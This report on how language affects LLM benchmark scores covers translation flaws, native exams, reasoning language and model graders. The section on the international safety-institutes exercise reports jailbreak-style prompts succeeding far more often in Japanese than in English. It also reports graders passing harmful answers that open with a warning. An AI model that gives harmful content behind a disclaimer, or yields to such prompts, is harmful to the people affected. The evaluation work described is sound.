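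The first version of this experiment seemed to show that rewriting affected American and Chinese models differently. The researchers noticed that their program had printed the option letters twice, as in "A. A.", in the rewritten items only. After they fixed this and excluded GLM-4.5, which rarely gave a readable answer, the difference between the two groups was 0.1 points.

In the exam comparison, GPT-4o scored highest on the translated questions, with 78.4% against 76.7% for DeepSeek and 72.7% for Qwen-Max. On the Chinese exam questions, it scored 78.2%, well behind DeepSeek (84.5%) and Qwen-Max (85.1%). Translation may hold back models that are good at natural Chinese, or DeepSeek and Qwen-Max may know more about what Chinese exams cover. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports gaps of more than 20 points between locally written and translated questions for some models and languages.

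Lin and colleagues also found two world history items in the Chinese MMMLU that were entirely different questions from the English ones, an error that no correction factor would fix.

### Repairing a translation

Because an overall correction doesn't work, researchers repair the items themselves. Yukhymenko and colleagues translate each question together with its options, and use language models to improve the result. In one of their methods, the model writes several translations and then merges their best features into one. In another, which they call T-RANK, it does the following:

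1. It writes several candidate translations, for example five.
2. It ranks the candidates repeatedly, with the order rotated so that each candidate appears once in every position.
3. It corrects the winner, with all the candidates in view.

The rotation is meant to counter language models' tendency to favour candidates by position, but it did not fully work. With five candidates, the one shown second still got an average rank of 2.06, while the others averaged between 2.9 and 3.9.

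Researchers translated four benchmarks into up to eight languages of eastern and southern Europe and tested four small models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, on the new translations and on existing ones. Average scores were higher on the new translations, by 0.9 points on MMLU, 1.6 on HellaSwag, 2.4 on ARC and 3.4 on Winogrande. For Ukrainian MMLU, another language model rated the new translation better on 8,750 of 14,042 items and the old one better on 2,016.

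Higher scores do not prove that a translation is better, though Yukhymenko and colleagues treat them as further evidence that it is. A good repair can lower a score. To stop verb endings from giving away the correct noun in Winogrande, they printed all the possible endings. Gemma 3 12B scored 3.9 points lower on the new Ukrainian version than on the old one, perhaps for this reason, though the other three models scored higher. Scores may also rise because machine translations suit models for reasons other than accuracy.

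For Bulgarian, the researchers could compare their automatic translations with professional ones. The four models scored about 2.5 points lower on the automatically translated Winogrande and 0.8 lower on MMLU, but higher on HellaSwag and ARC. The researchers concluded that translating some benchmarks still requires people. *HealMed* (2026) compared expert-reviewed and machine-translated medical questions for 14 models and found the largest discrepancies in languages with few resources, so human reviewers are probably most useful there.

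Peter and colleagues used models to find faulty questions in the translated versions of MGSM. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, checked that the new version kept the original facts, and tested whether models could now solve it. They also improved the program that extracts the final number from each answer, which had misread French numbers such as 2.000 for two thousand. These changes cut GPT-5's gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2. About half of the gain in French came from the corrected questions.

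Correcting the test also nearly closed the gap between DeepSeek V3's English and Chinese scores. On the original test, the model scored 98.8% in English and 94.8% in Chinese, so it seemed to be worse at school maths in Chinese, even though a Chinese company made it. On the corrected test, it scored 100% in English and 99.6% in Chinese.

### What remains after repair

Some gaps between languages remain after a benchmark is corrected, which suggests that they are real weaknesses in the models. On the corrected MGSM, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. Gemma 3 12B scored 97.2% in English and 89.6% in Chinese, a gap of 7.6 points, down from 8.8 before the correction.

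Errors also remain in questions that most models still answer correctly, since nothing prompts anyone to check those questions. Peter and colleagues found the Thursday error only by reading the questions themselves. Their method also tends to raise scores, because it checks only the questions that models fail and accepts a new translation once models can solve it. If strong models fail a question because they share a weakness in Chinese, it could be retranslated several times until the wording is easy enough for them.

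The method also requires models that already solve nearly every question in English, so that a wrong answer to a translated question suggests a translation error. This limits its use for comparing the strongest models. On a test where the best models score 40%, most wrong answers are not caused by translation errors, so bilingual experts would have to check the items one by one.

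## Tests written in the language itself, and what they measure

Even a well-translated benchmark can test the wrong knowledge. MMLU includes questions on American law, accounting and history, which still measure knowledge of the United States when translated into Chinese. ARC, a school science test, asks why Nevada gets so little rain. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) doubt that this question belongs in a test for Icelandic, however good the translation.

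A score on a Chinese test depends on at least three things. The model needs enough Chinese to understand the question, and it may also need general knowledge, such as the boiling point of water, and local knowledge, such as how Chinese courts divide property after a divorce. An English test translated into Chinese requires Chinese but still tests American local knowledge. A native benchmark, written from the start in the language of the test, usually tests local knowledge of the place where that language is spoken instead.

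### How much of MMLU is about the United States

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) drew 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and had 200 annotators mark the ones that required cultural knowledge, geographic knowledge or familiarity with a dialect of English. By majority vote, 792 of the 2,850 questions (28%) were culture-sensitive and the rest were culture-neutral. Of the questions tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and about three-quarters of those required knowledge of the United States. The culture-sensitive share was about 3% in science and mathematics and 68% in the humanities.

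The researchers then ranked 14 models on each subset in 42 languages. On average, 3.4 models ranked differently on the neutral subset than on all 2,850 questions, and 5.7 ranked differently on the culture-sensitive subset. Chinese and Hindi were among the languages where rankings changed most.

Some of this difference would have appeared whatever the questions were about. The neutral subset makes up 72% of the full set, so its ranking can't differ much from the full ranking, and the smaller subset gives noisier scores. Science and mathematics also account for 45% of the neutral questions but 3% of the culture-sensitive ones, so a model might rank higher on the culture-sensitive subset because it is good at history in general. *Gold vs. Translation* reports a much smaller effect. It ranked 29 models in nearly the same order on both kinds of question in translated MMLU, with a Kendall's τ between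 0.91 and 0.94 (1 means identical rankings).

### When a translated test can replace a native one

The main experiment in *Gold vs. Translation* compares how 29 models perform on native tests and on DeepL translations of MMLU in five Nordic and Baltic languages.

| Native test | Language | Questions | Local content | Kendall's τ | Shared models in top five | Added predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
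| Skolprov (university entrance and licensing exams) | Swedish | 545 | 14% | 0.89 | 5 | 12.8 points, robust |
| Exam-ET (school exams) | Estonian | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 | 5 | 2.4 points, robust |
| INCLUDE (regional exams) | Lithuanian | 534 | 69% | 0.87 | 5 | 7.6 points, robust |
| NRK-Quiz (a broadcaster's quizzes) | Norwegian | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 | 4 | 4.1 points, robust |
| DanishCitizenTest (citizenship and residence tests) | Danish | 668 | 95% | 0.82 | 3 | 0.9 points, marginal |
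| INCLUDE (regional exams) | Estonian | 224 | 17% | 0.72 | 3 | 5.9 points, marginal |
| SwedishFacts (people and events) | Swedish | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 | 3 | 3.5 points, not significant |

Local content is the share of questions that GPT-5.2 labelled culture-sensitive. Its labels matched the majority view of three native speakers on 90.6% of 500 sampled questions. A τ of 0.89 means that about 19 in 20 pairs of models rank in the same order on both tests, and a τ of 0.51 means that about three in four do.

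Strong models do well on almost any test, so two tests can give similar rankings without measuring the same thing. To allow for this, the researchers fitted two regressions for each pairing:

baseline: native score = a + b × log(model size) + c × Belebele score

extended: native score = a + b × log(model size) + c × Belebele score + d × translated MMLU score

Belebele, the reading test, is the proxy for language skill. If the extended version predicts native scores better, the translated test contains information beyond model size and language skill. The last column of the table gives the improvement, in percentage points of variance explained. The researchers called a result robust if it was statistically significant and held up both when they resampled the models and when they removed any one of 17 model families.

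Translated MMLU was an adequate substitute for four of the seven native tests. It worked best for Skolprov, where 340 of the 545 questions come from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. Medicine is much the same in Sweden and the United States. Translated MMLU added little to the baseline for the Danish citizenship test and nothing reliable for SwedishFacts. Its small gain for Exam-ET is less worrying, because the baseline already explained 95% of the variation there.

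The share of local content alone doesn't predict how well a translated test will do. The translated test helped for NRK-Quiz, which is 86% local, but the result was marginal for the Estonian part of INCLUDE, which is 17% local, perhaps because that part has just 224 questions. SwedishFacts is also the only test without multiple-choice options, so its poor result may be partly due to the format. Adding each model's English MMLU score to the regressions did not change the broad pattern.

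These results are less reassuring for comparisons between frontier models. The 29 models ranged from under 1.7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and ranking models of such different sizes is much easier than ranking several leading models. Even so, the translated and native tests disagreed about two of the top five models in three of the seven pairings. The languages tested did not include Chinese.

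Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, reached a similar conclusion with 31 languages. Native speakers wrote 500 questions per language from popular Wikipedia pages, leaving out topics known worldwide. Human translators then translated the English questions into the other 30 languages and the questions from those languages into English. GPT-4o's score on a language's native questions ranged from 22 points below its score on questions translated from English to 14 points above it. Yet the 11 models ranked the same by average score on both kinds of question. An average over 31 languages would hide most advantages that models have in their main training language, since a model that is unusually good at Chinese gains in only one of the 31.

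### Who writes and checks the questions

Icelandic is useful for testing how much local authorship matters because it has several versions of the same benchmarks. Ingimundarson and colleagues sampled items from 12 of them, and three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, rated each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. They rated fewer than 10% of the sampled items from the machine-translated MMLU as valid, and none from HellaSwag. They found no severely flawed items in a version of Winogrande that people had translated and adapted for Iceland.

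Localization, which means adapting a test to local conditions, falls between translation and native authorship. One machine-translated version of ARC gave the people in its questions Icelandic names, which turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson and removed a clue about his work. Even so, raters judged 55% of its items valid, compared with 20% for a version that was not localized.

Tests built from native text could be flawed too. One grammar test used real Icelandic sentences, mostly from parliamentary speeches, with words deleted or swapped to make them ungrammatical. Some of the altered sentences were still grammatical, and only a sample of the test's Danish data had been checked. Whether native speakers had checked the items seemed to matter at least as much as where the items came from.

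The raters knew which tests were machine-made, which may have led them to judge those tests more harshly. The MMLU sample had only 28 items, and the raters often disagreed about them. The study also did not measure whether the flaws changed any model's ranking.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* recommends using translated tests to compare languages, localized tests to adapt the context, and native tests where the ability being tested depends on local knowledge. This seems sensible, though it leaves open how to combine the scores.

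### Do native tests agree better with human judgement?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, compared benchmark rankings of 30 models with their rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, a test made from real Chinese exam questions, compared with 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU and 0.49 for the Global MMLU version. They concluded that developers need tests written in the language itself.

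This evidence comes from one native test in one language. With 30 models, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.43 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.68 and 0.14 to 0.71 for the correlation of 0.47, so some of the difference could be chance. In the same Chinese comparison, two translated tests, ARC (0.82) and the maths test MGSM (0.86), also had higher correlations than CMMLU. The subject of a test may therefore matter more than whether it is native. Visitors to Chatbot Arena mostly ask for help with writing, reasoning and programming, so their votes are also a poor measure of whether a model knows Chinese history or law.

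### Chinese exams as the mirror image

The best-known tests originally written in Chinese, C-Eval and CMMLU, date from 2023. C-Eval has 13,948 questions at four levels, from middle school to professional exams, according to *EduEval* (2025). CMMLU has about 11,500 questions on 67 topics. *OmniEduBench* (2025) notes that their questions come from Chinese university exams, professional qualification tests and textbooks. Knowledge of China raises scores on these tests, just as knowledge of the United States raises scores on MMLU.

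Both are now too easy to separate the best models, since even Qwen2.5-72B scored above 90% on C-Eval. Researchers still use C-Eval for narrower purposes. *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?* (2026), for example, runs it alongside a translated test, MMLU-ProX. Newer native tests include Chinese SimpleQA, with 3,000 short factual questions, and *CNeo-Bench* (2026), which covers newly coined Chinese words.

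Chinese models often do better on questions originally written in Chinese, as DeepSeek and Qwen-Max did in the exam comparison by Lin and colleagues. But they don't always, and Llama 4 Maverick beat Qwen2.5-72B on Chinese SimpleQA. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports that Mixtral, a French model, scored slightly lower on both C-Eval and CMMLU after it was adapted to Chinese, until the researchers also trained it to follow instructions.

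Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the effect of language from the effect of knowledge, using about 80 models and 13 languages. They gave the models culture-neutral questions from Global MMLU in English and in the local language. They did the same with questions about local culture, which native speakers had picked from tests such as CMMLU. Then they took one difference from the other:

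knowledge advantage = (local questions: Chinese − English) − (neutral questions: Chinese − English)

The results are in log-odds, where a gain of 0.5 raises a 50% chance of a right answer to about 62%. The average model did worse in Chinese than in English on neutral questions (−0.44) but better on local ones (+0.48), a knowledge advantage of 0.92. Switching from English to Chinese on the local questions helped Chinese-made models by 0.79 more than it helped the others. Subtracting the same gap on neutral questions left 0.70. Nearly all of the Chinese-made models' extra gain therefore came from reaching local knowledge through Chinese, and very little came from general skill at the language.

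The neutral questions were translated into Chinese and the local ones into English. Errors in either set would raise the result, so they could account for some of the 0.92. This is a smaller problem for the 0.70, because Chinese and foreign models read the same translations.

Chinese models' advantage in Chinese also may not extend to other languages. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 questions about local culture in 11 language groups, written using local sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% correctly, GPT-5.5 55.1%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 50.4% and GPT-5.4 50.1%. While building the test, the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's Doubao and reviewed those that a model got right in more than three of five runs. This may have made the final set harder for those model families than for Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers.

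### Is the home advantage bias or a real skill?

There is a good case for counting local knowledge as a real skill. A law firm in Shanghai needs a model that knows Chinese law, and a model that learned it from Chinese text is better for that work. People don't usually call a medical exam biased because it favours models trained on medical papers. Chinese exams also favour knowledge of China, roughly as MMLU has long favoured knowledge of the United States.

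The argument that these tests are biased is that people often use the scores to support broader claims. If the claim is that one model reasons better or would be better at finding flaws in software, knowing Tang dynasty poetry is irrelevant, and a test that rewards it will overrate models trained on Chinese text. Some of the advantage may also come from having seen the actual questions rather than from knowledge. Exams and textbooks are often online, so a model trained on a lot of Chinese web text is more likely to have seen them.

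In this invented example, both models answer in Chinese and, for simplicity, all the local questions in translated MMLU are about the United States.

| | Model A, trained mostly on English | Model B, trained mostly on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 80% | 75% |
| Questions about the United States | 85% | 65% |
| Questions about China | 50% | 80% |
| Translated MMLU (72% general, 28% American) | 81.4% | 72.2% |
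| Native Chinese test (72% general, 28% Chinese) | 71.6% | 76.4% |

Model A scores 5 points higher than Model B on general questions. Its lead is 9 points on translated MMLU, but it trails by 5 points on the native test. For the Shanghai law firm, the native test correctly ranks B higher, and the scores on its questions about China are even more informative. As measures of general ability, the two tests are biased in opposite directions, and the general questions give the fairest comparison.

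The same advantage can therefore be an accurate measurement for one purpose and a bias for another. Evaluators could avoid much of the argument by reporting general and local questions separately, as Singh and colleagues recommend for MMLU. Evaluators could sort the Chinese exams the same way, since a physics question in C-Eval tests much the same physics as one in English. Sorting the questions would not remove differences in how well each model reads Chinese.

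### Native tests have no questions in common

The main drawback of native tests is that their scores can't be compared across languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) makes this criticism of INCLUDE, which collects exam questions in 44 languages. If a model scores 85% on MMLU and 80% on C-Eval, it may be worse in Chinese, or the Chinese exams may be harder. Evaluators can still compare two models on C-Eval, but a 5-point lead there may not reflect the same difference in ability as a 5-point lead on MMLU.

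In *MultiLoKo*, models scored higher in Tagalog than in all but one of the 31 languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers wrote easier questions, even though they followed the same instructions as the other writers.

Translating native questions into English allows models to be tested on the same questions in both languages, but it introduces translation errors. When Hupkes and Bogoychev did this, the languages ranked in much the same order by score (a correlation of 0.79), so many of the original differences between languages probably came from the questions and topics. Bengali was an exception. Its questions were the 26th easiest when the models answered in Bengali but the 4th easiest in English, which suggests that errors in Bengali often came from the models' weaker command of the language rather than missing knowledge.

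## The language of the prompt, the reasoning and the grader

Even with a sound test in two languages, an evaluator must still choose the language of the question, the language in which the model reasons, and the language in which a person or another model marks the answer. Suppose a Korean hospital tests a model on questions in Korean. The model may reason in English and reply in Korean, and a second model may mark the replies using English instructions. The hospital would still report the result as a Korean score.

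*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) divides a model's work on a question into three stages: understanding the question, reasoning in a dominant language such as English or Chinese, and writing the answer in the language of the question. A model can fail at any stage, and the final score doesn't show which.

### Which language a model reasons in

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Matters* that two of Alibaba's reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B, consistently reasoned in English whatever the language of the question, and replied in the user's language. The reasoning and the answer were in different languages in more than 90% of cases. A Swahili score for one of these models therefore mostly measures how well it reasons in English about a Swahili question.

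Asking a model to reason in another language often fails. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that models may fall back on their preferred language, usually English, even after an explicit instruction. Tam and colleagues avoided this by writing the first word or two of the reasoning themselves, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish, and the models continued in that language. But in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), one model kept to Chinese in only 70% of the responses where the researchers tried to force it to.

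Forcing a model to reason in a chosen language lets researchers vary the question language and the reasoning language separately. Tam and colleagues did this with four reasoning models on 32 subjects of MMMLU and averaged the models' scores. With English reasoning, the models scored 83.0% on the English questions, 83.1% on the Chinese questions and 48.8% on the Swahili questions. Translation errors may explain some of the 34-point gap between English and Swahili. When the models reasoned in the language of the question instead of English, their score fell by about 3 points in Chinese, to 80.2%, and by 13.5 points in Swahili, to 35.3%.

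Whether the question language or the reasoning language matters more probably depends on how much reasoning a task needs. Earlier studies with short reasoning found that understanding the question was the main obstacle, but *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* reports that the reasoning language matters more than the question language when models reason at length. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) kept mathematics problems in English, changed only the reasoning language, and found that accuracy could fall substantially.

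### English-heavy and Chinese-heavy models

None of these experiments includes a model known to have trained mostly on Chinese. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated the mixture of languages in the training text of several open-weight families by having a model from each write 100,000 texts with no prompt and counting the languages. For Llama 2, whose developer published its mixture, the estimated ranking of languages agreed fairly well with the real one (Kendall's τ of 0.77 to 0.80). The estimate for Qwen3 was 73% English and 23% Chinese. The "Chinese-heavy" models below therefore probably trained mostly on English, with an unusually large share of Chinese. The estimates come from smaller members of each family, whose mixtures may differ from those of the larger ones.

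Takase and Honda then gave ten models the MGSM school maths problems in 11 languages. Each prompt included six worked examples with solutions in English, Chinese or Japanese, which led the model to reason in that language. The table leaves out the six models built for Japanese or adapted to it.

| Model | Estimated Chinese share of training text | Chinese questions, English reasoning | Chinese questions, Chinese reasoning | All 11 languages, English reasoning | All 11 languages, Chinese reasoning |
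|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.8% | 87.6% | 89.6% | 87.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.2% | 76.8% | 80.8% | 74.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.1% | 89.2% | 84.8% | 88.1% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 66.4% | 60.0% | 66.2% | 54.9% |

On the Chinese questions, the two American models lost 4.4 and 6.4 points when they reasoned in Chinese, while the two Qwen models gained 2.0 and 4.0. The test has only 250 problems, so Qwen3's 2.0-point gain is five problems and may be due to chance.

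Tam and colleagues made a similar comparison on 500 harder maths problems in Chinese. Reasoning in Chinese lowered QwQ-32B's score by 1.8 points and Qwen3-30B's by 2.0. They also tested two models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had retrained to imitate its own reasoning model, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Reasoning in Chinese raised the Qwen-based model's score by 1.4 points and lowered the Llama-based model's by 5.2. DeepSeek retrained both, so the difference probably reflects the original training text (or size, since the Qwen-based model is larger) more than the developer's country.

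Across both experiments, models trained on American corpora scored about 4 to 6 points lower when reasoning in Chinese, while the Qwen models ranged from losing 2 points to gaining 4. The losses were much larger in other languages. In Tam and colleagues' maths test, reasoning in the language of the question instead of English lowered scores by an average of 8 points in Korean, 19 in Japanese and 32 in Swahili. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba, tested models on 500 problems in 18 languages, from school level to Olympiads. It similarly found that forcing models to think in English helped, while forcing them to think in the language of the question usually hurt.

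Takase and Honda conclude that a model can do best when it reasons in a language that was frequent in its training corpus. LLM-jp-3.1 fits this conclusion. They estimate that its base model's pretraining data was 36% Japanese, and it averaged 49.2% when reasoning in Japanese and 43.7% in English. But Sarashina2.2, at an estimated 21% Japanese, did better in English (46.2% against 41.7%). A version of Qwen2.5 that the company ABEJA adapted to Japanese fell from 80.0% to 46.5% when it reasoned in Japanese. A language's share of the pretraining data therefore can't fully explain which reasoning language works best, and the language of the worked solutions in post-training may matter as much.

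The reasoning language also changes how long the reasoning is. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gave eight reasoning models moral dilemmas in English and Chinese and had them reason about each dilemma in both languages. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English reasoning. The paper suggests that models may skip steps in Chinese, but the difference in length is weak evidence for this, because Chinese text can be that much shorter with the same content.

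### Do Chinese models score higher when prompted in Chinese?

Models trained mainly on Chinese text do better on questions about China when prompted in Chinese. On mathematics, science and general knowledge, prompting in Chinese gives no consistent gain, and scores mostly differ by a few points in either direction.

The best evidence on questions about China is the study by Zhang and colleagues. Six Chinese-made models did better on these questions when asked in Chinese than in English. The gain was 1.07 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance of a right answer to about 74%. The gain for other models was 0.28, enough to raise 50% to 57%. On the culture-neutral questions, every model scored higher in English, including the Chinese ones. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the result may not carry over to reasoning models, which can in effect translate the question first.

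Results on other tasks are mixed:

| Task | Model | Developer's country | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (MGSM) | Qwen3-32B | China | 95.6% | 89.6% |
| Physics problems | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Physics problems | QwQ-32B | China | 53.0% | 53.6% |
| Physics problems | o3 | United States | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Common sense (BrainBench) | Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 77.3% | 83.3% |

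The school maths figures are from Takase and Honda and are for models reasoning in the language of the question. Faulty translations may account for much of the 6-point loss, since correcting them nearly closed a similar gap for DeepSeek V3. The physics figures are from *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025). Of the three physics models, only DeepSeek-R1 did noticeably better in Chinese, and an older, much weaker DeepSeek model did slightly worse.

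American models can gain from Chinese prompts too. *BrainBench* (2026) found that the models it tested scored 2.6 points lower in Chinese on average, but the change ranged from an 8.3-point loss for GPT-5.4 in thinking mode to a 6.0-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6. If the test had included only Chinese models, readers might have attributed a 6-point gain to training mainly on Chinese text.

The effect of prompt language can vary by task, even for a single model. *SchemaGUI* (2026) asked five Chinese models to design software interfaces. On average, DeepSeek-R1 and two small Qwen3.5 models scored 2 to 4 points higher with Chinese prompts, while two larger Qwen models scored 2 to 3 points lower. All five did better in Chinese at designing a calculator, with one rising from 33 to 56, but four dropped by 7 to 12 points on an image editor. Because results differ so much between tasks, the averages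 depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

### Who or what marks the answer

A program can grade multiple-choice and numerical answers in any language. Essays, conversations and refusals need a person or another model to grade them. It is easier to get a grade from a model than to find people who can judge answers in Telugu or Farsi, but the model's grade may be inaccurate.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model graders outside English or in several languages. In an influential English study from 2023, strong graders agreed with people more than 80% of the time. According to the review, this result doesn't carry over to other languages, because verdicts change with the language of the prompt and graders often overrate answers in languages they handle poorly. Most of the papers relied on a single grader. Graders also tend to favour longer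 answers and their own output, which is a problem when an American model compares American and Chinese models.

Fu and Liu tested five graders in 25 languages. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the graders' mean agreement was about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower in languages with little training text, even for graders trained to be multilingual. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that the reliability of a small Qwen grader differed by 23 points between Hindi and Swahili. Stronger graders probably vary less between languages.

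### A joint test in ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI, ran the most thorough check of automated graders against human judgement. It published a summary in February 2025, and *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

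The exercise measured whether models handle harmful requests safely, which is a different matter from capability, but the grading problem is the same. It went as follows:

1. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts from existing English tests into nine languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.
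2. Singapore ran them, with the English originals, on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B.
3. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not and noted whether it was a refusal.
4. Human annotators from the institutes marked the same answers.

By the human marks, one model averaged 85.1% acceptable answers and the other 73.7%, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. The grader and the annotators disagreed by more than 5% in six of the ten languages:

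| Language | Disagreement | A problem the annotators described |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | The grader missed many refusals and many unacceptable answers |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Answers were often in English, or unrelated to the question |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | The grader accepted an answer that leaked the first letter of a secret name |
| Farsi | 8.9% | The grader missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer |
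| French | 8.3% | Disagreement was mostly about what counts as a refusal |
| Korean | 6.7% | Human reviewers also disagreed, and one changed their mind on a second look |

The Farsi problem shows how a grader can make errors specific to one language. The models tended to begin a Farsi refusal with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt refusal can seem impolite, while English refusals usually opened with "I cannot". A grader that looks for the English pattern will undercount refusals in Farsi. Across the whole exercise, the most common cause of disagreement was that the grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

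Japan published enough detail to show how the grader's errors changed the scores. People judged 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable. The grader caught only 41 of those, and it rejected none of the answers that people had accepted. This model's share of acceptable answers was therefore 89.8% by the grader's marks and 79.8% by the human marks. For the other model, the figures were 97.3% and 92.5%. The grader's leniency shrank the gap between the two models from nearly 13 points to 7.5.

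The true disagreement may be larger than the table shows, because the annotators could see the grader's verdict and might have been swayed by it. Most languages also had few annotators and little cross-checking.

Models also often replied in the wrong language. One model answered 62% of a set of Japanese prompts in English, and one answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. An evaluator has to decide whether a good English answer to a Telugu question counts, and that decision could change the Telugu score more than any grader error.

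#### Running the tests in different places

Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on their own systems to see whether the computing environment changed the results. The report gives no figure for the effect. Singapore repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and considered the results consistent enough to use a single run per language.

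Where annotators lived clearly affected the marking. The Canadian annotator for Cantonese pointed out that T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a request to copy it, meant to test respect for copyright, was harmless there. Annotators also disagreed when a model gave much the same answer in French and English to a question about disabling copyright protection. Only the French annotator considered it detailed enough to be harmful. Vij and colleagues report that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth may have come from the annotators.

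The network also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, which is closer to measuring capability. The United Kingdom ran 40 tasks in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each, and Japan separately compared Japanese and English. The network's summary doesn't give scores by language.

### One model, two behaviours

In late 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI. CAISI asked the model the same questions in four languages and measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers aligned with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very small in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

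Some of the difference could come from the grading, since a grader may be stricter in one language than another. But a ratio of nearly four to one is hard to explain that way, and DeepSeek's models show a similar pattern in a different kind of test. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how strictly DeepSeek and Western models judged moral dilemmas. DeepSeek differed most from the Western models on Mandarin prompts about institutional topics such as corruption. In English, the difference was about a tenth as large and not statistically significant. The study attributes this to political moderation of Chinese-language content, though it didn't test the cause directly.

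If the CAISI figures are right, an evaluator who tested Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would find little censorship and miss the heavier censorship in Chinese. The average of the English and Chinese figures, 16.5%, is too high for English and too low for Chinese.

### Same language or best language?

Testing every model in the same language sounds like a fair way to compare them, and so does testing each model in the language it does best in.

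The choice of reasoning language can change which model scores higher. On the Chinese MGSM questions, Gemma 3 27B led Qwen3-32B by 1.6 points when both reasoned in English, but Qwen led by 4.8 points when both reasoned in Chinese. If each used its better language, Qwen led by 0.4 points, which is one problem out of 250.

The same-language rule suits the hospital, which wants to know which model will work better for people who use Korean. The evaluator should fix the question and answer in Korean and let the model reason in any language, because that is how the hospital will use it. An exception is a hospital whose doctors need to read the reasoning. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes research in which prompting models to reason in the requested language made their reasoning easier to check but reduced accuracy.

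The best-language rule suits the official's question about the hardest things a model can do, because someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the language. Testing every model in English could understate the capabilities of one that works better in Chinese. The experiments above suggest that the shortfall in mathematics and physics would usually be 4 points or less, but they mostly involve 2025 models of about 30 billion parameters, and today's frontier models may differ.

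A weakness of the best-language rule is that the highest of several scores is partly luck. Qwen3-32B did best on the English MGSM questions when it reasoned in Japanese, scoring 96.4% against 95.6% in English. That difference is two problems, which is weak evidence that Japanese is its best language for English maths questions. An evaluator can reduce the effect of luck by choosing each model's language on one set of questions, scoring the model on another, and trying the same languages for every model.

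Neither rule works for censorship, because no language is "best" and each group of users needs its own figure. For safeguards against misuse, the official needs each model's result in its worst language, because an attacker will look for that language. In Japan's run of the joint exercise, attempts to trick one of the models into ignoring its instructions succeeded 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese.

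## Random error, bias and whether a test measures the same thing in two languages

Qwen3-32B solved two more problems when it reasoned in Japanese, but that gain could easily be luck. Luck of this kind is random error, which shrinks as the test grows, so a longer test would show whether the gain was real. Mistranslated questions cause bias, an error that pushes scores the same way every time. A longer test would not remove it, because a translator who gets one question in ten wrong will do so however many questions there are.

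### Two points of luck and three points of bias

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions that someone could have asked. If a model would get a share p of all of them right, its score on n questions has a standard error of:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on a 500-question test has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or about two percentage points. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within two standard errors of the true figure, between 66% and 74%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

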